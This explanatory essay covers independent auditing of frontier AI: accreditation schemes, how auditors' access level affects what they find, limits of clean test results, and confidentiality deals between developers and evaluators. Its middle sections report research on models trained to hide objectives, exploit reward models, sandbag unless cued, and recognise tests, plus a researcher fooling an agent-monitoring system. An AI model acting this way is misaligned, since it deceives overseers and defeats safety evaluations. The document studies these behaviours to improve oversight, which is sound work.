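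Because so few people assess frontier models, a developer could search in good faith for an evaluator and fail to find one. It could also set its requirements so high, or its fee so low, that nobody suitable applied. A public list of accredited evaluators would help regulators tell these situations apart. The Code's legal force is limited in any case, since according to the European Union, following a code of practice does not create a presumption that a developer has complied with the Act.

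### An auditor of auditors

For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The US Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Accounting firms must register with it before they audit companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors visit the firms, select some of their completed audits and check whether the evidence supported the conclusions. The board can fine a firm or revoke its registration, and a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its standards.

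The AI version would also be a nonprofit. Specialists outside government would write its standards and could revise them faster than legislators could, but the government would have the final say, which would give the standards authority. Regular reviews of completed audits would show how a firm behaves on an ordinary job better than observing audits in progress, because auditors will probably take more care when they know that an accreditor is watching.

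Brundage and colleagues also want the people and organisations that evaluate AI to set up an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. A firm might, for example, qualify to test a model's knowledge of biology but not to check how securely a developer stores its weights. A lower tier could let new firms do simpler work. Until an official inspector exists, AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would pay for independent studies of auditors and publish the results to give buyers some information.

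The main practical difficulty is finding inspectors. They would need the same rare skills as the auditors, and the best-qualified candidates may have worked for the firms they would inspect. Inspectors would also have to see much of the confidential material behind an audit, and developers that hesitate to show their model weights to an auditor are unlikely to want to show them to an inspector as well.

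Evaluators have started writing their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, wrote AEF-1 to set minimum conditions on access, independence and transparency. Evaluators can cite it when a developer offers poor terms, which is easier than making the whole case themselves. But AEF-1 is voluntary, and when it launched there was no accreditor to check who followed it. It also deals mainly with the terms on which evaluators work, so an incompetent firm could meet its conditions.

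### State-licensed verifiers

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have given private organisations a larger role. An organisation seeking to verify AI systems would have submitted a plan to the state, explaining which risks it would look for and what it would require of developers. If the state approved the plan, the organisation could have certified developers that met its requirements. Early versions of the bill called these bodies multistakeholder regulatory organisations, but supporters now usually call them independent verification organisations.

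Developers would have taken part voluntarily, and certification would have given them some protection against lawsuits over injury or property damage. Supporters hoped that verifiers would compete to develop better tests, and that the state could supervise a handful of them instead of writing detailed technical rules itself.

Competition could also favour the verifier with the easiest requirements, particularly when every certificate brings the same legal protection. The state would have to notice lax verifiers and withdraw their licences, so it would still need experts who can judge verifiers' methods. If a verifier approved a dangerous system by mistake, the legal protection might also make it harder for people harmed by the system to win compensation from the developer. Brundage and colleagues warn against such a gap in liability. They include Bri Treece of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes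 independent verification organisations.

SB 813 stalled in the California Senate's appropriations committee in May 2025. SB 53, which the state enacted later that year, does not license anyone to verify what developers publish. Similar proposals have since appeared in other states.

### Box-ticking, cost and premature agreement

Accreditation can turn into a check on paperwork. An accreditor can easily confirm that an auditor has had 24 hours of training, but not that she can apply her knowledge of AI, which ISO/IEC 42006 also requires. A yes-or-no form can make the two look equally well established. Brundage and colleagues list this kind of box-checking among their main worries about frontier auditing. They want auditors to follow a standard process but choose their own methods and widen the audit when they find something unexpected. Inspectors would then have to judge whether those choices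 were sensible, which they can't do with a checklist.

The cost falls hardest on small firms. Many of them presumably earn part of their income from advice, and to certify management systems they would have to stop selling advice on them. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires certifiers to have insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to their clients' turnover. A five-person firm certifying a major AI developer might need far more cover than it could afford.

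Brundage and colleagues suggest that small assessors could work as subcontractors or form consortia. Either arrangement could suit frontier audits, but ISO/IEC 42006 prohibits certifiers from outsourcing their ISO/IEC 42001 audits to other firms, though certifiers may still hire individual outside experts. The rule is meant to keep one firm responsible for quality, but it could also exclude specialist firms from these audits.

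Britain decided against relying on accreditation for now. The EU's experience partly supports that caution, since it set dates for its high-risk rules and then had to postpone them because the standards weren't ready. But a government could already require assurance firms to be independent, employ experienced staff and report honestly, because none of these requirements depends on agreement about how to test a model. It could add technical requirements as testing methods become established.

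Such accreditation might have ruled out the bank's £15,000 firm if that firm routinely accepted whatever access a vendor offered. But it would not have set a limit on the acceptable gap in shortlisting rates, so two accredited firms could still have reached opposite verdicts on the same tool while complying with the terms of their accreditation.

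## Does deeper access change what assessors find?

Since 2025, researchers have compared assessors with different access to the same system. They plant a fault in a model and ask people who don't know what the fault is to find it. The researchers can then check the findings against the right answer, which a real auditor never has. The experiments are small, but they suggest that training data and the ability to retrain a model help assessors a good deal. Seeing the model's internal activity has helped much less so far.

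### Searching for a hidden objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues published an experiment on a language model that secretly pursued the wrong objective. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second system that scores answers in place of a human judge. Reward models have biases, and the researchers trained their chatbot to exploit some known ones. It tried to give answers that a reward model would score highly, even if they were no use to the person asking. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it.

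*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports on an experiment in which four teams tried to find a strange objective that a model had been trained to pursue. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send queries, failed. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, success depended heavily on samples of the training data. That makes sense, because material that teaches a model a strange objective is likely to look strange itself. A team that can search it may read about the objective before seeing the model act on it.

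However, four teams are too few to settle the question. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail through bad luck or lack of skill, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with only queries. That team also lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which mattered more. The teams also examined only one model with one kind of fault. A developer who had hidden an objective on purpose would presumably not hand over the training data that produced it, and a flaw that arose by accident might leave nothing so easy to search for.

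### Models that underperform on purpose

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder contest run by the UK's AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the input contained a hidden cue. The other three were not trained to underperform, but the team gave two of them odd, harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to mislead investigators. A second team of three or four people had to identify which models were underperforming and on which tests.

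The investigators first had 160 person-hours in which they could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers used to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models on a few correct answers. They were counted as right about an underperforming model if they were at least 90 per cent confident that it was underperforming, and about an honest model if they were no more than 50 per cent confident that it was.

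| Model | The truth | Investigators' confidence that it was underperforming, without training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The assessors got one model right without training access and two with it, fewer than they could have expected to get right by tossing a coin. After the first stage, they wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy.

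Black-box methods failed because Cedar imitated a weaker model's mistakes convincingly, while the harmless habits made honest models look suspicious. The probes correctly signalled deception in one of the underperforming models, but they also gave false alarms, so the investigators didn't trust them enough to use them. Taylor and colleagues think the verdicts would have been somewhat better if the investigators had relied on the probes. White-box access gave the team correct evidence that it couldn't tell apart from the false alarms, which is roughly what people who put professional skill first would have predicted.

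Training access helped more. Training on a single correct example restored both underperforming models to their full ability. A model that can't do a task will seldom learn it from one example, so a big jump in score suggests that the model could already do it. But the scores of some honest models rose too, so a jump doesn't prove that a model was hiding its ability. The technique is more reliable for finding the worst a model could do, because the assessor doesn't have to decide whether the model was hiding anything.

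The experiment used ten models, counting a practice round, and one team of investigators, which is too few to estimate a detection rate for any method. The investigators also had more time by the end, which may explain some of the improvement. It is also unclear how well the result would apply to a model that chose to underperform for reasons of its own. Such a model might resist retraining better than these did, or its reasoning traces might reveal what it was doing.

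### When queries beat a look inside

Because human teams are scarce, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. The behaviours included deferring too readily to users, opposing AI regulation and being secretly loyal to a particular country. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

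With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best sets of tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6 and 58 per cent. They used another AI model to write varied prompts, including some that began the target's answer for it or dropped the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did less well. On one of the easier groups of models they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but they made almost no difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. One tool, meant to push the models towards honesty, reduced the overall rate to 22.3 per cent.

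This is the best evidence against assuming that more access leads to better findings. It doesn't show that a customer's access is enough, because the tools that did best need control over the exact text the model receives, which a chat window doesn't offer. None of the 13 sets included training data or fine-tuning, the kinds of access that helped most in the other two experiments. The agent also ignored some tools, failed to pick out the useful signals, or saw the evidence and didn't work out what it meant. A better auditor might have got more from the same internals.

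The benchmark also suggests that the three successful teams in the hidden-objective experiment may have had a fairly easy target. The agent found faults most easily in models that had learned them from documents describing the behaviour, and Marks and colleagues had trained their model in a similar way.

### What clean test results can prove

In these experiments, everyone knew there was something to find. An assessor in an ordinary audit often finds nothing, and has to judge how strongly that suggests there is nothing to find.

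Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in a fraction *p* of its conversations, and an assessor tests *n* conversations chosen at random. The chance that she finds no dangerous answers is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the failure rate is 1 per cent and she runs 300 tests, the chance is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. So after 300 tests without a failure, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, since a higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit at this confidence level is 3 divided by the number of tests, if none of them fail.

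| Clean tests | Highest failure rate she can't rule out | Failures a day at that rate, in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |

The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests alone can't show that. A limit of 1 in 10,000 may be good enough for an embarrassing answer, but it isn't for instructions that help someone make a pathogen.

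The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Criminals don't choose their prompts at random, so 3,000 clean results from ordinary conversations reveal little about what someone could extract by trying for a week. Tests can also miss narrow faults. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, so an assessor could have run a million biology tests without noticing.

Small samples also make it hard to measure what a model can do. When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, The Decoder reported. A model with a true success rate of only 55 per cent on such tasks would still complete all five about 5 per cent of the time (0.55^5). METR therefore gives no precise estimates for models above the 16-hour level. Even with access to the model's weights, METR would need more long tasks to solve this problem.

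### Models that appear to recognise tests

A clean test result is weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. GPT-5.5 answered correctly in Apollo Research's test, but showed signs of suspecting it was being tested in 52 per cent of samples. A model that behaved perfectly only when it was suspicious could look better in such a test than in ordinary use.

If the model suspected it was being tested in 52 per cent of 3,000 clean tests, only 1,440 would provide evidence of its normal behaviour. The highest failure rate the assessor couldn't rule out would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 480, which would not be disastrous. If it were suspicious in 99 per cent of the tests, she would have 30 useful ones and a limit of about 1 in 10. If it recognised every test, she would learn nothing about how it behaves in use, however many tests she ran.

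An assessor with black-box access can't make this correction, because she has little way of knowing which tests the model recognised. Reasoning traces help. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. Neither the review nor the answers changed the model's test scores.

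Traces are only a partial remedy, since a model might recognise a test without writing anything about it. Developers have not solved the problem either, despite having complete access to their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states that its analysis of misaligned models is limited partly because the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

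### Access without enough time

METR said in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time and with only simple software around it. It expected that more effort would have produced better performance. When an assessor is trying to show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, underestimating its performance makes it look safer than it is.

The underperformance experiment gives a rough idea of how much extra time might help. The investigators ran out of time before they could train any model on the hacking challenges, or train Yew at all. Taylor and colleagues later tried both, and concluded that the investigators would probably have caught Oak and become less suspicious of Yew. If so, they might have got four models right instead of two, with the same access. But Taylor and colleagues knew the answers by then, which makes any method look better than it would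 have in the contest.

### What assessors learned inside Anthropic

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the right answer, so the evidence consists of cases in which an assessor saw something outsiders couldn't. In one of the clearest, reported by METR (2026) in June, a METR researcher spent several weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's own AI agents for serious misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI agent, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. No customer could have found this weakness, because no customer deals with those monitors. The same access also made the finding less alarming. METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had been able to read the researcher's notes.

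METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report allows a more direct comparison, because the report has public and private versions. The dispute concerns an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company meets the threshold when it sees, or expects to see, its models improve twice as fast as they would have without much help from AI, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speedup.

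The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

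METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold, and agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed it.

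The private version supported a different reading without proving the public one false. Anthropic had also given readers some warning. According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, the public report said the company was less confident than before that it was below the threshold. Still, "not yet" suggests a more comfortable margin to most people than 1.97 does. An outsider with only the public text could not have made METR's calculation.

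On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share offering that it had now met the threshold. Zinner quotes the company as basing this decision on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from current models, so the filing doesn't show that METR was right about July.

METR needed an unredacted document, not model weights, to find the discrepancy, and such a document is one of the easiest things for a developer to share. But a document's accuracy is limited by how well its author interpreted the data. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report from the internal text alone, and they call their review relatively lightweight.

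METR had more information when it reviewed the February report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. The report's evidence included a survey about how people used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". It also criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Earlier, METR (2025) had followed up on a draft of Anthropic's first sabotage report and received additional non-public evidence, which led Anthropic to revise the report and METR to revise its review.

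Testing a model can't answer some questions, such as how quickly its developer is improving the next one. In September 2026, METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 using ordinary query access, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to check. For a broader view of how far AI was automating Anthropic's research, METR (2026) refers readers to its separate assessment, which drew on far more internal information.

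Nearly all these cases come from one assessor and one unusually open company. Developers that refuse access produce no such cases, so the known cases can't be used to estimate how often assessors with deeper access would find something wrong. METR also has some interest in showing that its access was worthwhile, although it has published findings that suggest otherwise.

### Where access changed little

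Outsiders find serious faults using only public access. The artist who showed that Midjourney reproduced copyrighted images needed only an account, and access to the weights would hardly have made the demonstration more convincing. Public access works well when a fault is visible in the output and the assessor wants to show that it exists.

Assessors with inside access can also confirm what a company has already said. METR read an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and thought it generally represented the evidence clearly, though some parts needed more analysis (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). The review didn't uncover a hidden problem, but it is useful to readers who had no other reason to trust the company.

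METR agreed with the February report's conclusion because of evidence from outside the company that had appeared since the model's release. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of those fields. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

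Deep access can also leave an assessor with data that is open to several interpretations. METR says this about much of the redacted evidence in its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its main analysis found that benchmark scores had recently risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. But Brinsa reports that other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

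Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased models METR added make this explanation hard to defend. Adding them moved the estimate only from about 1.7 to about 1.9, a small change relative to the uncertainty.

People with less access were sometimes more confident. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She works at METR but had not taken part in the assessment or seen the unredacted version. Her conclusion is about the autumn, so it doesn't contradict her colleagues' doubts about July. It rests on figures that METR could publish only because Anthropic had given it access. Anthropic's own staff could see everything but still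 had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

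## Can sensitive information be shared and the findings still be checked?

METR calculated the figure of 1.97 from a document that Anthropic would not publish. Such access raises two separate problems. The assessor needs to see confidential information without leaking it, and readers who will never see it need some way to judge the assessor's claims about it. Perfect security would solve only the first problem, because readers would still have only the assessor's word.

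### Confidentiality agreements and house rules

A non-disclosure agreement deters an assessor from sharing a developer's sensitive information and lets the developer sue if she does. But it can't stop hackers or make leaked information secret again, so protecting the information depends heavily on how the assessor handles it from day to day.

METR (2026) reports that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. An unreleased model gets a codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it may see its outputs or know which company made it. For each evaluation, METR makes a copy of its testing code that only those researchers can open. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

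Some of the slips it warns about are easy to make. A meeting's title can appear on the screen outside the room. An employee who says that METR can't access a certain model narrows down which ones it can. Even a bet on a public forecasting site can reveal what someone knows.

These practices protect developers reasonably well, but a five-person assurance firm would struggle to copy them. They also limit what the public learns. METR tells its staff to use only public information when commenting on a developer, except in official publications. An evaluator who knows from confidential information that a company's announcement is misleading therefore can't tell a journalist. She has to put it in a report, which the company may be entitled to redact.

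### Reading rooms

A company can also have the assessor examine sensitive information on the company's own premises. Lawyers often use a reading room, where visitors may study documents but not take copies. The closest equivalents in AI are the on-site arrangements of autumn 2026. Anthropic gave METR's team company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI will do much the same for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

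When assessors work on site, the weights and documents can stay on the developer's systems, so there is no copy at the assessor's office to steal. But an assessor can still remember a training method, which may be one reason OpenAI has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for its assessors.

An assessor who works on the company's machines gives up some secrecy, because the company can in principle see which files she opened and which tests she ran, work out what she suspects, and train its next model to pass her tests. She also sees only what the company has put on those machines, unless she has the right to look elsewhere.

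### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a part of a computer whose hardware protects data during processing, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Enclaves are most useful when each side has information it wants to keep from the other. For example, a government institute may not want a developer to see its questions about dangerous biology, and the developer won't hand over its model's weights.

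*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a pilot that OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, ran with staff from Anthropic and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and the institute each put their sensitive information on their own server, along with a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher could then write a test program using only the mock versions. Both organisations read the program and the rules on what it could use and reveal, and signed their approval.

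Next, the hardware produced a signed record of the software running inside the enclave, from the start-up code upwards. Each side could check this record through an outside verification service, a process called attestation. The model and the questions were then encrypted and sent to the enclave. The program ran, the results went to the researcher, and the enclave deleted what was left and shut down.

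GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows from a biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run.

If every new test needed fresh approval, an assessor could run about 17 in an eight-hour day. That might be enough for a fixed list of questions, but it would be far too few for red-teaming, where each prompt depends on the last answer. The two sides could instead approve one flexible program that accepts any prompt. But the more a program can do, the harder it is to be sure it won't reveal something about the weights.

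In the pilot, the researcher could still see the model's architecture, meaning its design as opposed to its weights. Large models run on many chips at once, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of signals between chips could leak information. Both sides also have to trust the chipmaker and whoever runs the verification service. And an enclave enforces whatever the parties signed, so if they carelessly approved a program that printed out the weights, the enclave would run it.

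OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* announces a later test that used the pilot's software on a commercial model rather than a stand-in.

### Proving which model gave an answer

An assessor who can't see the weights also needs to know that she is testing the model in actual use. The vendor of the bank's CV tool could run her test CVs through a carefully balanced version of the model and real applicants' CVs through another. Cryptography offers a way to detect this.

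The vendor starts by publishing a fingerprint of the model's weights. If the weights are *w*, the fingerprint is *h* = H(*w*), where H is a hash function, a procedure that turns any file into a short string. It is practically impossible to find a second file with the same fingerprint. Each time the model turns an input *x* into an output *y*, the vendor attaches a zero-knowledge proof of this statement:

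*There are weights w such that H(w) = h, and a model with weights w, given x, produces y.*

Anyone can check the proof without learning anything else about the weights. If the vendor supplied proofs for the assessor's test CVs and for a sample of real applications, and the fingerprints matched, she would know that the same weights had scored both.

She would still need the test to find out whether those weights were fair. The proof would also not detect a change to the software around the model, such as a new filter that rejects some CVs before the model reads them, unless it covered that software too. The main obstacle, as with other zero-knowledge proofs, is the amount of computation. A suitably designed enclave could do something similar with less computation by signing the fingerprint together with the answer, but then she would have to trust the chip.

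### What developers and assessors agreed in 2026

The most prominent frontier assessments of 2026 relied mainly on contracts and controlled access, so the terms mattered more than the cryptography.

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot with four companies in early 2026, METR tested the companies' internal models and gathered information on how they used and monitored AI. It then wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report last, and no company had the right to approve its text. This gave METR more independence than some of its earlier agreements, which had required it to submit reports for approval.

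METR disclosed a serious gap in the procedure. Any company could leave the pilot before approving the use of its information, and METR wouldn't tell anyone. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew because it disliked its private report. METR also mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that this judgement was subjective and that the companies removed some interesting supporting detail without any note to readers.

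Anthropic's October arrangement gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto METR's published conclusions, though it can require redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

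OpenAI's four agreements differ from one another. Some of the details below come from OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.
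- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the company's control of them.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them.

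| Term | METR's four-company pilot, February to March | METR at Anthropic, from October | OpenAI's assessors, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Top internal models, raw reasoning traces and non-public information | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, data and records |
| Payment | None, though developers give METR free use of models | The same | None for Transluce; OpenAI pays for its computing |
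| Scope | Risks from AI agents inside the companies | Risk assessments of a single company | Agreed separately with each assessor |
| Veto | None over the public report, but companies could leave unannounced | None over conclusions | Transluce controls its report, but can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Redaction | Any non-public information about the company | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information |
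| Delay | A week's notice of the draft, with no right of approval | METR's November assessment came out a week after its work at the company ended | OpenAI may request a delay |

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any request for further access.

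Two of OpenAI's restrictions could leave large gaps in what the public learns. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about that model, even if its behaviour is the most worrying. Apollo Research can publish what an employee tells it in an interview only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said that the company had ignored a warning, and no document recorded this, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't repeat the allegation. The rule protects OpenAI from false claims, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

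Other terms help the reader. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, which goes further than OpenAI's May guidance to evaluators. OpenAI can't demand a redaction from Apollo Research simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions of its work an essential part of the deal.

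Apollo will also assess four claims that it has named in advance. One is that training did not encourage models to subvert control, and another is that reasoning behind any such attempt would be detectable. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building assessments around developers' safety claims in this way. Because readers already know the four claims, they will notice if the final report has no verdict on one of them.

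### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how fast AI is accelerating research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the fullest test so far of whether deep access can produce a finding that outsiders can check. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The work began in August, two months before Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR.

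According to the news summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the exercise from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly half a year of one person's work, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

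The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they had performed. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only "well-specified" tasks, which have clear goals and results that are easy to grade. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Not everyone on its team agreed with the main conclusion.

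Part of the evidence was the benchmark analysis that gave a figure of 1.9. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it allowed only for uncertainty in each model's score, not for the choice of models. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

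METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration AI had caused, and its rough guess was 80 per cent. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic is now moving at twice its old speed, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without the extra help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up but now, with AI's help, tried far more of them.

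Anthropic's staff also answered informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, by adding emoji to a message. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who can prepare an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait for it to run, and it may not produce anything useful. The gap between 12 and 2 is a good reason to have outsiders make the estimate.

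### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

METR used that right to open the report with a summary of the redactions and to include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to METR, the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some descriptions had to be vague because precise ones would have revealed the confidential information.

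Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since the data covered how it trains its models and where it uses its computing power. But it is somewhat hard for outsiders to assess, because only people who have seen a particular number could say whether it would help a competitor.

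An assessor can therefore help readers by judging the redactions as well as the evidence. METR did this in 2025 when it reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage report, concluding that the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. METR (2026) assessed the redactions in a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, against four criteria, including scope. In the November assessment, METR reported Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

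### What a reader can still check

Readers can reproduce the part of the benchmark analysis that uses released models, because those models' scores are public. They can also see how the estimate changes under different assumptions, because METR published those results. But the case for a lasting acceleration relies on the unreleased models. Readers have to trust METR about those, and METR in turn trusted Anthropic's records.

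Outside readers can't check the guess, which drew on interviews and internal data, that AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration. They also can't judge how long the acceleration might last. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that could slow research even as AI gets better at it. This is probably the most important omission for anyone deciding how urgently to regulate.

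The estimate of the current pace depends less on the hidden evidence. Without that evidence, a reader would still have METR's benchmark estimates, which range from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgement is hardly more precise, since METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The two ranges measure different things, but comparing them suggests that the hidden evidence helped METR more in explaining the acceleration than in measuring it.

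McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but Anthropic's agreement adds little reassurance. The company may have had a reason to confirm even alarming findings, because it was about to sell shares and news of rapid progress can attract investors as well as worry regulators. Confirmation would be more valuable from people with no stake in the answer who could repeat the analysis. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's arrangement with METR that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

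If Anthropic later releases the models behind the estimate, outsiders can test them to check whether the recorded scores were accurate. But they still won't know the date when most of Anthropic's employees first got to use each model, which METR needed to place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

### A confidential copy for a regulator or board

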